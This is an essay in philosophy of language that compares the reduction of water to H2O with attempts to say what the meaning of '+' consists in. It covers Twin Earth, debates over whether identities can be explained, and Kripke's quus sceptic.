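# Whether the constitution of meaning needs an explanation that the constitution of water does not

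## The question, and how water was reduced to H2O

Some facts hold because of other, more basic facts. The stuff in a glass is water because it is H2O, and a pan of water is hot because its molecules are moving fast. Philosophers say in such cases that the basic fact *constitutes* the other, or that the other *consists in* it. This is different from one fact coming earlier and causing another. Much of metaphysics, the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what depends on what, is an attempt to find out which facts consist in which others.

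Meaning is a standing problem for that project. The sign "+" means addition. Two crossed strokes of ink mean nothing on their own account, so presumably something about the people who write them gives them their meaning, and a natural proposal is that it is how those people use the sign. They write "12" after "7 + 5 =". They mark a child's "13" wrong. That gives two claims of the same form:

- This is water because it is H2O.
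- "+" means addition because of how people use it.

Most philosophers accept the claim about water once chemists have shown how H2O accounts for the way water looks and behaves. If asked why H2O should be *water*, many reply that an identity needs no explanation. They rarely accept the claim about "+" so readily. Even someone who grants every fact about how people use the sign can ask why those facts amount to meaning addition, rather than something slightly different, or nothing. Saul Kripke invented a sceptic who presses this question, and many philosophers who are not sceptics think that anyone with a theory of meaning should answer it. Perhaps they are right and water is a special case, or perhaps they are asking something about meaning that nobody would think of asking about water.

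A *meaning fact* is a fact about what a word, thought or internal state means, for example that "+" means addition. (For thoughts and other internal states, philosophers tend to use the word *content*, which covers what the state is about and how it represents that thing.) A *base fact* is a fact that somebody proposes as what a meaning fact consists in, and it must be stated without any talk of meaning. It might concern use, dispositions (what people would do if asked), causes or history. "People use '+' to express addition" is not a base fact, because expressing addition is already a matter of meaning, whereas "people write '12' after '7 + 5 ='" at least looks like one. *Horwich on Meaning and Use* uses the term "non-intentional" for properties that pass this test. A *constitution fact* is the fact that a certain base fact constitutes a certain higher-level fact. That being H2O constitutes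 being water is a constitution fact too.

Paul Horwich, who defends a use theory of meaning, gives an example. According to a review of his *Reflections on Meaning*, he holds that the ink mark "bachelor" has its meaning in virtue of a basic regularity in its use, namely that people accept the sentence "The bachelors are the unmarried men". The base fact is that people accept this sentence, and the meaning fact is that the mark means what it does. People argue about the constitution fact, which is that the base fact constitutes the meaning fact.

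Philosophers use "in virtue of" to express a relation they call *grounding*, in which one fact makes another obtain without causing it. Dasgupta (2017), in *Constitutive Explanation*, treats "grounding" as a label for one ordinary sense of "because". If asked why there is a table here, we could say that it's because someone put it here yesterday, or because there are pieces of wood arranged in the shape of a table. Both answers are good, and they don't compete, since only the first is about how the table came to be here. Dasgupta argues that we can use "because" in the second way, and settle serious questions with it, without believing in a special grounding relation out in the world. The comparison between water and meaning requires only this ordinary sense of "because".

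### Words for kinds

Water is the standard example because of work Kripke and Hilary Putnam did, largely independently, around 1970. They were writing about *natural kinds*, which are sorts of thing, such as water, gold or tigers, whose members share an underlying structure that scientists can discover. *Externalism without Essentialism* defines them more cautiously, as kinds whose members share some theoretically important property, one that appears in laws and supports inferences about their other properties. The *nature* of a kind, or its essence, is what it is to be a thing of that kind.

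Kripke argues in *Naming and Necessity* that the familiar marks of gold, such as its yellow color, "fix the reference" of the word "gold". Speakers use the marks to pick out the stuff, and from then on the word stands for that stuff, whatever further investigation shows it to be like. On an older view, a word like "gold" abbreviates a description, and Kant apparently thought it part of the very concept of gold that gold is a yellow metal. In a lecture of January 1970, printed in the book, Kripke asks his audience to imagine that gold is really blue and looks yellow only because peculiar atmospheric conditions around the gold mines have produced an optical illusion. He thinks the newspapers would announce that gold has turned out to be blue, not that there is no gold, so having the familiar marks is not necessary for being gold. It is not sufficient either, since iron pyrites looks like gold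 to the untrained eye but is fool's gold, not a second variety of gold.

How could a word do that? Kripke imagines a somewhat artificial baptism, in which people introduce "gold" for the substance that the items over there, or almost all of them, are instances of. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, has someone point at a glass and say "this liquid is water". What the speaker conveys, according to Putnam, is that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, where two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. Finding out whether they agree may take any amount of science. Let *x* range over samples in all possible worlds (ways things could have been), and let *s* be the sample in the actual glass. Then:

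*x* is water if and only if SameLiquid(*x*, *s*).

The letter *s* always stands for the actual sample. Putnam rejects the rival reading, in which we compare *x* with whatever fills the glass in *x*'s own world, so that water could be different liquids in different worlds.

Putnam argues for the first reading with a science fiction story. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes, which its inhabitants call "water", has a long and complicated formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first take it for water and correct themselves after a chemical analysis. Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, before anyone on either planet could have done the analysis. A speaker on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth have the same feelings and the same inner monologue, but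 Putnam holds that one is talking about H2O and the other about XYZ.

The story teaches something about both water and the word "water", and the two lessons are easy to confuse. The liquid is water because of its structure, but the word stands for that liquid partly because it is the one the speakers have around them and partly because of other people. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet his "elm" applies to elms and not to beeches because some people in his community can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Using a word while leaving it to others to settle what it applies to is called *deference*.

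The formula also implies that if the sample in the glass is H2O, and having the same important physical properties means being H2O, then nothing in any possible world is water unless it is H2O. "Water is H2O" is therefore a *necessary a posteriori truth*, one that could not have been otherwise but that people can know only by investigation, not by thinking about the word. Philosophers before Kripke had mostly assumed that there were no such truths. Kripke argues that anyone who objects that chemists might have found something else in the glass is slightly misdescribing a real possibility. Someone could have had exactly our evidence, the same look, feel and taste, in front of a liquid with another structure, but that liquid would have been fool's water. Putnam made the same point in a shorter paper, *Meaning and Reference* (1973), where he says it is conceivable that water isn't H2O, in that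 experiences could rationally convince us of it, but it is not possible.

### The four steps

With this account of the words in place, the reduction of water to H2O comes out as a piece of reasoning with four steps.

The reduction begins with *appearances*, the superficial features by which people recognise the kind. For water, Kripke lists its feel, its look and perhaps its taste (though he suspects the taste comes from impurities). Other appearances are that water quenches thirst, freezes in winter and boils on a stove. People can establish appearances without knowing what the stuff consists of, though not always at a glance.

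Next, investigators discover that the samples share a structure. They might have found that the samples did not. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have much the same texture but quite different compositions. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, have proved to have a single underlying cause, while others have proved to be only clusters of symptoms. If lakes and rivers had contained different liquids that shared only their looks, then on Putnam's view anything that looked enough like them would have been "water".

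The third step is to show that the shared structure explains the appearances. Without this step, the second would be of little use, since samples of a liquid have many things in common. In *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970), Putnam already treats this idea as part of what a kind term conveys. To call something a lemon or an acid is to suggest that it probably has certain characteristics (yellow peel, a sour taste in dilute solution) and that some "essential nature" shared with the rest of the kind probably accounts for them. He leaves it to scientific theory to determine what that nature is. For acids, he says, it is being a proton donor.

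Boiling shows in detail what such an explanation looks like. At sea-level pressure, water boils at about 100 °C, while hydrogen sulphide (H2S), whose molecule has a sulphur atom in place of water's oxygen, boils at about −60 °C. Hydrogen sulphide would be expected to have the higher boiling point, because its molecule has nearly twice the mass of water's (34 units against 18). Among substances of similar structure, heavier ones usually boil at higher temperatures because bigger molecules with more electrons attract each other more strongly. The next two compounds in the series fit this pattern. Replacing sulphur with selenium raises the boiling point to about −41 °C, and replacing it with tellurium raises it to about −2 °C. If water followed the same trend, it would boil somewhere below −60 °C and the oceans would be gas.

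Hydrogen bonding makes water an exception to the trend. A liquid boils when its molecules have enough energy to break away from their neighbours in large numbers, so its boiling point depends on how strongly the molecules attract one another. Oxygen attracts electrons much more strongly than hydrogen does, so the shared electrons in a water molecule sit closer to the oxygen. This leaves the oxygen slightly negative and the two hydrogens slightly positive, and each hydrogen is attracted to the oxygen of a neighbouring molecule. This attraction is a hydrogen bond, and a water molecule can take part in about four at once. Sulphur attracts electrons only a little more strongly than hydrogen does, so hydrogen sulphide forms such bonds only weakly. Separating water molecules therefore takes far more heat, which is why water boils at a temperature some 160 degrees higher than hydrogen sulphide.

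That explanation shows why a large collection of H2O molecules boils at 100 °C. A single molecule has no boiling point, and Needham (2000), in *What is water?*, points out that it has no temperature either and doesn't quench thirst. The explanation doesn't depend on the word "water" or on anyone having noticed water. To reach a conclusion about water, we need a further premise linking water to such collections of molecules.

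The fourth step is to supply that premise by inference to the best explanation, that is, by accepting a hypothesis because it would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals do. Morris (2011), in *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, sets out Ned Block's version of the argument. Scientists can explain why lowering the average kinetic energy of H2O molecules makes them form a lattice. If water is H2O, temperature is average molecular kinetic energy, and freezing is the formation of a lattice, this also explains why cooling water makes it freeze. Without these identities, the explanation covers only the molecules, and the correlations between what they do and what the water does remain unexplained. Block claims that we should believe the identities because of the explanations they make available.

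Jaegwon Kim objected that this is not really explanation. If water is H2O, then the fact about cooling water and the fact about slowing molecules are one fact, and the identities merely let us describe it twice. Block replied that explaining is like knowing. A person can know that the pond froze without knowing that a lattice formed, and can likewise have an explanation of the lattice without yet having one of the freezing. Morris finds the reply coherent but notes that it shows only that identities can help explain, not that they do so better than the alternatives. For water, though, the alternatives look poor. Someone who held that water merely accompanies H2O would have to say what this second thing in the glass is, and what it does that the H2O isn't already doing.

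The conclusion could be either that water *is* H2O or that H2O *constitutes* water. On the first view, there is a single property, which people pick out in two ways. On the second, there may be two properties, with things having one in virtue of having the other. The four steps alone don't decide between these views, and defenders of either can accept all the chemistry. The term "constitution fact" covers both.

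Chemists would call "water is H2O" a simplification. Needham stresses that ordinary liquid water contains whole molecules, charged fragments of molecules, and larger groups of molecules linked by hydrogen bonds, in proportions that shift with the conditions. He takes this to show that all those arrangements count as one substance because of how water behaves in bulk. He also finds it implausible that a liquid with a radically different structure could match water in every systematic respect. That is a problem for reading Twin Earth as chemistry, but less of a problem for the thought experiment, which requires only that people in 1750 couldn't tell the two liquids apart. "H2O" can stand in for the messier description, whatever it turns out to be.

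None of the four steps explains why H2O yields *water*, which seems odd if one comes to them from the debate about meaning. The chemist explains why H2O boils and freezes when it does, and so on. The philosopher adds that people use "water" for whatever has the structure of these samples, and that completes the reduction. Some would say that these two contributions together already explain why H2O yields water. Others would say that nothing is missing.

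### What a request to explain meaning might be asking for

"Why does '+' mean addition?" is ambiguous in a way that has caused a good deal of trouble.

One could explain the plus sign's meaning by giving its history. The sign probably began as a scribe's shorthand for the Latin *et*, "and"; it spread through German commercial arithmetic in the late fifteenth century, and schools have passed it on ever since. This explains the meaning in Dasgupta's first sense of "because", the sense in which a table is there because someone put it there, and philosophers on every side of the dispute can leave it to historians. On some theories, though, a word's history is also what its meaning consists in. Kripke thinks that a speaker who has never seen gold can refer to it because the word reached him along a chain of speakers leading back to people who had. On a theory like that, the same chain of events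 explains how the word came to have its meaning and is also the base fact in virtue of which the word has it now, but these are two different claims about the chain.

Or someone might already have a candidate base fact and want to know why it yields *this* meaning. Given how people use "+", why does it mean addition, and not some other operation that gives the same results in every sum anyone has worked out? This person is asking for an explanation of a constitution fact. The corresponding question about water is why being H2O makes the stuff water and not something else. Most people find that question slightly silly and the one about "+" deep, but it is not obvious how much weight to give that difference.

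One can also ask a more general question, which is what it is for anything to have a meaning at all. "+", "bachelor" and "water" have meanings and a coffee stain does not, and one might want to know what that difference consists in before considering any proposal about what gives "+" its particular meaning. The corresponding question for water is what it is to be a chemical substance, or for two samples to be samples of the same substance, and it has something like an agreed scientific answer. Needham gives a criterion from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Mixing two different substances, however similar, produces a definite change in entropy (a measurable quantity that physicists tie to heat and temperature), while mixing two lots of ordinary water produces none. One can state that criterion without mentioning water. Philosophers have not agreed on a comparable criterion for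 meaning, and a philosopher who asks for more than a correlation between use and meaning may be reacting to that lack.

The dispute is about these last two requests: why a given base fact yields the meaning it does, and what having a meaning is. Someone could answer the second and still have no idea why this pattern of use gives "+" the meaning it has. But an answer to the second would help in assessing answers to the first. If having a meaning were, say, a matter of there being correct and incorrect ways to apply a word, then one could check whether a proposed base fact settles which applications are correct. A philosopher without any such account has much less to check against, and it is hard to tell whether the feeling that something remains unexplained is evidence of a gap in the theory of use.

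## Whether anything explains why H2O is water

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask why H2O is water. "Identities don't have explanations", Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker wrote in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999), to which Chalmers and Jackson replied in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001). One of Block and Stalnaker's examples is Mark Twain, who was Samuel Clemens. People can ask how he came to have two names, or what evidence there is that both names are his. But someone who has heard the answers to both questions and still asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens seems to be asking why that man is himself.

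The same treatment would eliminate the question about water. Kim took this view as early as 1966, in a passage that Morris quotes. Kim agreed that we need to explain why there is H2O wherever there is water, and the explanation is that water is H2O. But Kim thought it was nonsense to then ask why water is H2O.

### Whether an identity can have an explanation

One argument against asking why H2O is water is that identities don't call for explanation because they could not have been otherwise. Papineau makes this argument in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, and Kim later spelled it out in a passage that *Are identities unexplainable?* examines. Kim's reasoning is that we can ask what about this world makes something true if it merely happens to be true, but not if it is true in every possible world, since then its truth doesn't depend on anything special about this one.

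Necessary truths can have explanations, and mathematicians give them all the time. For example, the sum of the first few odd numbers is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. This is necessarily true, but it can still be explained. Starting from one dot, a square array grows to the next size when someone adds an L-shaped border, and the successive borders contain 3, 5, 7 dots and so on. Morris makes the general point about mathematics, and adds that people who refuse to explain identities still use necessary identities to explain necessary correlations.

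The other reason is that an identity is only the fact that a thing is itself, which is too trivial to explain. Morris sees a tension between this and Block's argument for the identity, which relied on the identity helping to explain why water freezes when cooled. "Water is water" would not help explain that. So if the identity does help, it must be more than the trivial fact, and then it is hard to see why nothing could explain the identity itself. Identities can explain other identities. For example, Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens because Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne and Samuel Langhorne is Samuel Clemens. Similarly, water is H2O because water is that stuff (pointing at the lake) and that stuff is H2O.

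Morris admits that these explanations are not deep. Any two of the three identities imply the third, so each could be explained by the other two. He concludes that Papineau may well be right that identities don't *need* explaining, but that it is a mistake to say they can't be explained.

*Are identities unexplainable?* looks for explanations of identities that don't just appeal to other identities. It considers two-level identity criteria. The usual example, from the logician Gottlob Frege, is that the direction of one line is the direction of another if and only if the lines are parallel. If someone asks why two streets run in the same direction, "because they're parallel" is a reasonable answer. Similarly, on Putnam's account of "water", the liquid in the lake is the liquid in a chemist's flask of H2O because the two samples agree in their important physical properties. This at least looks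 like an explanation of an identity, although someone could insist that it is only evidence for one.

### Deriving the facts about water

Chalmers and Jackson think that Block and Stalnaker have run two issues together. An identity may be basic in the sense that no deeper fact in the world makes a thing the same as itself. It doesn't follow that the identity is basic for *us*, something that nobody could work out from other truths. Chalmers and Jackson claim that an ideal reasoner could work out that water is H2O, given four kinds of information:

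- P is the complete truth about microphysics, including its laws.
- Q is the complete truth about what every conscious being's experience is like. Chalmers and Jackson add it because people apply words like "hot", and plausibly "water", partly by how things feel and look, and they don't want to assume that physics settles what experiences feel like.
- T is a "that's all" clause, which rules out anything in the world beyond what P and Q require. P by itself is compatible with there being angels.
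- I is a "you are here" marker, which gives the thinker's own identity and the present time. Without it, someone who learned that one planet has lakes of H2O and another has lakes of XYZ couldn't tell which planet was home.

Let M be any ordinary truth about things like water, such as that water is H2O or that it covers much of this planet. The claim is that anyone with the concepts in M could know the following by reasoning alone, if memory and time were no obstacle:

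PQTI → M.

The arrow rules out only the case where PQTI is true and M is false. *A priori derivation* is working out one truth from others by reasoning and a grasp of the concepts.

For water, the derivation would go roughly like this. From P, the thinker works out the large-scale physical facts, such as where the big collections of H2O molecules are, how they flow and what happens to them in the cold. From P and Q together, she works out the experiences that these collections cause in people nearby. With I, she can tell which collections are in her own surroundings. She now knows, without having used the word "water", that a clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes around her, falls on her as rain and consists of H2O. Because she has the concept of water, she can identify this liquid as water and conclude that water is H2O.

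That last step may seem illegitimate, since nobody has defined "water". Chalmers and Jackson reply that people take such steps without definitions, and they give an example from the literature on knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet most people who hear the story judge that it isn't *knowledge*. They can judge this without a definition of knowledge, which philosophers had been trying and failing to produce for four decades when Chalmers and Jackson wrote.

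The derivation is also compatible with Kripke and Putnam's view that water is necessarily H2O. If the thinker were told that the lakes contain XYZ, they would conclude that water is XYZ. But that is only a judgement about what to say if the lakes turn out to contain XYZ, and it doesn't imply that water could have been XYZ. The derivation is also consistent with the fact that nobody can infer "this glass contains water" from "this glass contains H2O" just by thinking, because the premise about the glass leaves out what is in the lakes.

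Chalmers and Jackson argue that it matters whether the identity of water and H2O is derivable, because if it weren't, it would function like an extra law of nature. We would infer it from regularities and add it to physics to get any conclusions about water. Calling it an identity would mean that we believed in fewer things, but we would still be assuming something that physics didn't supply.

### Whether the derivation needs more than the concept

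Block and Stalnaker object that scientists settle identities partly by preferring simple theories, and that this preference isn't part of the concept of water or heat. Suppose molecular motion does everything heat does, and so does a non-physical "ghost heat". Then there would be two kinds of heat, and it would be false that heat is molecular motion. Physics doesn't exclude ghost heat. We dismiss it because it complicates matters for no benefit.

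Chalmers and Jackson agree about how we dismiss ghost heat, but they point out that T already excludes it. We rely partly on simplicity to discover that T is true, and the derivation starts from T. This seems a fair answer, because they never claimed that anyone could learn PQTI by pure thought.

A harder version of the objection concerns what to say in awkward cases. When people learned that "jade" was applied to two minerals, they decided that there were two sorts of jade. When "rheumatism" turned out to cover several diseases, the word came to stand for the syndrome they had in common. Block and Stalnaker doubt that people know what to say in all such cases just by understanding the words. They think that we draw on theories and methods absorbed from a scientific culture, even when we judge these cases from an armchair.

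Chalmers and Jackson answer with an argument about what could justify the verdicts. Take the belief that the world is fairly simple, and suppose that it justifies what we say about water. Now consider the hypothesis that the world is a mess. We can still say what would count as water in the mess, and a belief that is false on that hypothesis can't be what justifies us. So the belief may have helped to shape our concept, or the thinker may derive it from PQTI along the way, but it isn't an extra piece of evidence she needs. (They allow that some words are indeterminate, and that people then just choose.)

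This argument works against beliefs about how the world is. It may not work against a rule of method such as "apply words so as to keep your theory simple", because a messy world wouldn't make the rule false. Chalmers and Jackson could count the rule as part of being rational, so that the ideal reasoner already has it. Block and Stalnaker would presumably reply that "a priori" then covers a lot of what they meant by scientific method. The two sides would then be close to disagreeing only about what to call the rule.

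Schwarz, in *Bridge Laws versus Descriptivism*, argues that the dispute depends on how a word comes to stand for something. If "water" stands for whatever plays the water role (for example, filling the lakes and quenching thirst), then anyone who grants that H2O plays the whole role must also grant that H2O is water, since a glass can't be full of two different liquids at once. Block and Stalnaker can allow a second possibility only if something other than the role, perhaps a causal chain, connects the word with the stuff. But then, Schwarz says, one can add the facts about the causal chain to the premises, and it again follows that H2O is water.

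Papineau doubts that words like "water" have the descriptive meaning that a derivation would need, and he thinks that names plainly lack it. In a reply to critics, he says that someone can understand "Tully" (another name for Cicero) without knowing how to identify Tully in a purely physical description of the world. Yet nobody finds it mysterious that Cicero is Tully. Papineau also asks what a derivation would explain. Ordinary evidence, such as the fact that water and H2O both expand on freezing, already explains why we believe that water is H2O. Once we accept the identity, we can use it to explain how water behaves, whether or not anyone could have derived it. I think Chalmers and Jackson's best answer is that a derivation reduces the number of things we have to accept without deriving them from anything else, but Papineau can reply that nobody ever complained of having to do this with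 water.

### The step from atoms to molecules

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, argues that there is a gap in the step from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom to a molecule of H2O. Everyone discussed so far takes it for granted that this step is not mysterious. Schaffer sets aside the later step from H2O to water.

Someone could know everything about the three atoms, including how they are bonded, and still wonder whether they compose anything. Some metaphysicians, called nihilists, hold that there are only the smallest things and never any wholes. Schaffer thinks that they are probably wrong, but he can find no contradiction in their view and no observation that would refute it. A perfect picture of the atoms would look the same whether or not there was also a molecule. And if the atoms do compose something, there is the further matter of what it is like. We assume that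 masses add up:

mass of H2O = mass of H + mass of H + mass of O,

which in round numbers is 1 + 1 + 16 = 18. Schaffer imagines a view on which wholes exist but have no mass, no location and no effects. He can't see why anyone would hold it, but it is consistent, so the rule for adding masses tells us something that logic and the concept of a molecule don't.

Schaffer concludes that explanations of this type have three parts: the more basic facts, the less basic fact, and a principle linking them. The principle links these facts as a law of nature links a cause to its effect, and it isn't another basic fact alongside the facts about the atoms. *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?* (2019) gives the example of a koala, which, on Schaffer's view, exists because of its smallest parts, not because of those parts plus a law of composition.

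Chalmers and Jackson anticipated a doubt about adding masses, and they let anyone who has it write the relevant principles into P. This protects their derivation, but the derivation would then show only that getting from physics to water takes no linking principles beyond those in P, which is weaker than showing that it takes none.

### Pain, and constitution without identity

Nearly everyone agrees that there is one case in which an identity still seems to need explaining. Joseph Levine pointed out in 1983 that if scientists discovered that pain is the firing of C-fibres, we would still want to know why their firing feels the way it does. He called this the "explanatory gap". (C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever the right physical state turns out to be.)

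Morris reports Levine's later view that identities have no explanations. Levine thinks that when a request to explain an identity seems to make sense, it is really a request to explain how one thing can have two different properties. If I wonder how this grown man can be the little boy I met twenty years ago, I am wondering how the same person could have been so different then. So if it still makes sense to ask why pain is C-fibre firing, that suggests there are two properties after all. Morris replies that this argument loses its force if ordinary identities can have explanations too.

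Papineau thinks we don't really believe the identity. People who call themselves materialists say that the brain "generates" consciousness or "gives rise to" it, but nobody says that H2O gives rise to water. They can also imagine a creature with all our physical states and no pain, but they can't make sense of Cicero existing without Tully. Papineau thinks the question would go away if we fully accepted that pain was C-fibre firing. He is less sure why we resist. One of his suggestions is that thinking about an experience often involves having or imagining it, while thinking about neurons doesn't, so the neurons don't seem to include the experience.

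Mark Johnston tried to remove the contrast by arguing in 1997 that water isn't identical to H2O either. Benbaji sets out Johnston's argument in *Varieties of the Manifest*. If water is identical to H2O, then so are ice and water vapour. But then ice is identical to water vapour, which is absurd. Johnston concludes that H2O *constitutes* water, as a lump of matter constitutes a statue, and that water is a "manifest kind", one whose instances we recognise by how they appear. Pain's physical basis would likewise constitute pain without being identical to it, so there would be no special puzzle about pain.

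Benbaji thinks the argument about ice doesn't establish Johnston's conclusion. Whatever seems like pain is pain. For water to be like pain in this respect, whatever seemed like water would have to be water, including the XYZ on Twin Earth. But someone can deny that ice is water and still hold that water has to consist of H2O. One can also avoid the absurdity without giving up much. Young people and old people are all persons, but it doesn't follow that the young are old. Similarly, "Ice is H2O" may put ice in a class rather than identify it with anything. In *Constitution and the explanatory gap* (2008), Benbaji examines four arguments for a gap between pain and the brain and finds that replacing identity with constitution undermines none of them.

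Giving up the claim that water is identical to H2O also means giving up the easiest way to dismiss the question of why H2O is water. It is silly to ask why a man is himself, but not why a lump of bronze constitutes a statue. Johnston can answer with a principle he takes to be a priori, that whatever accounts for a thing's characteristic causal powers constitutes it. H2O accounts for how water boils and freezes, so H2O constitutes water. Benbaji accepts that the principle is a priori for water, because we think of water as a material stuff, but not for pain or for red. If we suspect that a gold ring is fake, our suspicion is about what is inside it, but if we suspect that a red-looking thing isn't red, we check the lighting or our eyes.

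### What each view implies for meaning

If meaning addition is the same thing as having a certain use, then on Block and Stalnaker's view it makes no sense to ask why that use amounts to meaning addition. A use theorist would still need evidence that the identity is true, and the fact that true identities need no explanation is not evidence for this one. There is also reason to doubt the identity, because "+" and "plus" mean the same even though people write one between numerals and say the other aloud. If different uses can constitute one meaning, the meaning isn't identical to any one of them. Papineau allows that where different physical states can realise one mental state, it is reasonable to ask why each of them does. To answer, we have to know what the mental state is in general, which he thinks we could learn by investigation as well as by analysing concepts. For meaning, we would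 need an account of what it is to have a meaning at all.

Papineau's diagnosis of the puzzle about pain doesn't apply to meaning. He remarks that we don't resist the idea that an unspoken belief that Jack stole the tarts is something physical, because there is nothing it is like to have the belief. Yet people do ask why a physical state should be that belief and not another. Anyone who wants to explain that question away needs a different account of why people ask it.

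On Chalmers and Jackson's view, meaning has to meet the same standard as water. Someone who knew all the base facts and had the concept of meaning should be able to work out that "+" means addition. They believe that truths about what people think follow from PQTI, but they don't argue for this in the paper. They also restrict the water derivation to speakers who don't defer to anyone, and their example of the astronomer Leverrier suggests why the restriction matters here. Leverrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. His wife, as they imagine her, used it for whatever he was looking for, so she would need to know his intentions to work out which planet Neptune was. Because intentions have content, a derivation like hers can't show that content follows from facts stated without mentioning content, unless someone first derives his intentions from such facts.

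On Schaffer's view, a theory of meaning may use a linking principle that can't be derived, just as an account of molecules does. But the theorist would have to state the principle, and the rule for masses, which gives the mass of any whole from the masses of its parts, sets a fairly high standard. A comparable rule for meaning would give a word's meaning from any pattern of use.

For meaning, Johnston's view would require a counterpart to his principle about causal powers. Perhaps whatever explains a word's characteristic effects constitutes its meaning, and finding it would be much like the chemist's work. A philosopher who thinks that meaning is primarily a matter of which uses of a word are *correct* will object that this principle picks out the wrong thing, since incorrect uses also have causes.

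## What Kripke's sceptic demands of a fact about meaning

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that nothing makes it true that a person means one thing by a word and not another. Kripke presents it as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and has an imaginary sceptic make it.

Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, retells the story with a man called Jones. Jones has done plenty of sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Somebody asks him for 68 + 57, and he says 125. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers. He doubts whether Jones, going by what he has always meant by "+", ought to be giving the sum. Perhaps Jones has always meant *quus*, a function that Kripke defines like this:

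*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

In that case Jones should have said 5. All his earlier answers fit this hypothesis, because the two functions agree for numbers below 57.

Kripke takes the hypothesis that Jones meant quus to be false. Something must then make it false, and the sceptic asks what that is. The sceptic asks about the past only because he needs words with agreed meanings to state his challenge. If nothing settled what Jones meant then, nothing settles what he means now. The sceptic could use a number other than 57, since everyone has done only finitely many sums.

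According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic lets Jones cite any fact, including his thoughts and feelings as well as his behaviour, and grants him a perfect memory. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, concludes that the challenge isn't about knowledge in the usual sense. If Jones can survey all the facts and still can't find one that makes "+" mean addition, there is no such fact.

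### Use, instructions, images and special states

Jones's past use of "+" obviously won't do, since it fits both functions.

Jones might say that he learned addition from a general instruction rather than a list of examples. The instruction might have been to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot. But Jones has also counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" he meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 whenever the heap combines two others, one of which had 57 or more things in it. Any instruction consists of words, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about each of them. Boghossian argues that it makes no difference if the instruction is a thought, because a thought also has content, and something has to give it that content.

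Kripke argues that we can't answer the sceptic by pointing out that addition is a simpler function than quaddition. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what Jones meant, but it doesn't explain what either hypothesis states. The sceptic wants to know what would make either of them true.

Another candidate is what goes on in Jones's mind when he adds. Even if he always had a particular feeling, like a distinctive headache, when he saw "+", he couldn't tell from it whether to say 125 or 5. A mental picture might help more, but only with a way of applying it, because a picture of a cube can stand for a triangular prism if someone projects it in an unusual way.

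Jones could also say that meaning addition is a basic mental state, distinct from any feeling or disposition, and that there's nothing more to say about it. Kripke grants that this reply may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate and says it leaves the state completely mysterious. Others appeal to what Frege called a sense, an abstract object that determines which function "+" stands for. The sceptic will ask what makes it the case that Jones grasps the sense for addition and not the one for quus.

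### Dispositions

Kripke spends far longer on dispositions. Jones would have said 125 if someone had asked him for 68 + 57 last year, so perhaps he means addition because he is disposed to answer with the sum. This proposal rules out quus as first defined.

Jones's dispositions don't rule out every function like quus. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to add them. Miller defines *skaddition*, which gives the sum when Jones can grasp both numbers and calculate with them, and otherwise gives 5. Jones's dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition. The same difficulty arises outside arithmetic. Boghossian points out that "horse" applies to any horses there may be on Alpha Centauri, though nobody is in a position to call them anything.

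The usual reply is that dispositions show themselves only when conditions are right. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, gives the example of salt, which is disposed to dissolve in water but won't dissolve in water that is already saturated. Similarly, Jones may be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers even though his life is too short and his memory too small for him to do it. Kripke objects that nobody can tell what Jones would do with a brain stuffed with extra matter. Boghossian, following Jerry Fodor, thinks Kripke is asking too much. Physicists can't say everything that would be true if gases were ideal, yet they know how the volume of an ideal gas would vary with pressure. Boghossian doesn't think every idealisation is legitimate, though. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that doesn't give it the ability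 to overtake hares. Nobody has a general account of which idealisations to allow, and Boghossian thinks it is up to Kripke to show that this one is illegitimate.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Jones regularly forgets to carry. If he means whatever function his answers follow, he never gets a sum wrong, because he is correctly computing a different function. Boghossian's example is a man who on dark nights calls some cows "horse". If "horse" means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, it means *horse or cow*. Consulting other people won't help, because 17,000 people like him would make the same mistake about the same cow on a dark night.

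Anyone who wants to keep the theory therefore has to select the right dispositions, say the ones Jones would show in ideal conditions, and describe those conditions so that they exclude error without mentioning meaning. Miller doubts that anyone can do this. Asked for "68 + 57", Jones would answer 11 if he meant subtraction by "+", and 3,876 if he meant multiplication. The ideal conditions have to rule out these possibilities and endlessly many others, and the obvious way to do so is to add that Jones means addition, which mentions meaning.

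For sums Jones can work out, it seems right to answer that the test concerns him as he is. To find out whether a lump of sugar would dissolve, nobody needs to stipulate that it mustn't turn into sand first. For enormous sums, though, the theorist has to imagine Jones with a longer life and a larger brain, and there are many ways to enlarge a brain. After some enlargements he would go on giving sums, and after others he might start saying 5. The natural choice is the enlargements that leave him meaning the same by "+", but then the theorist is assuming what the theory was meant to explain.

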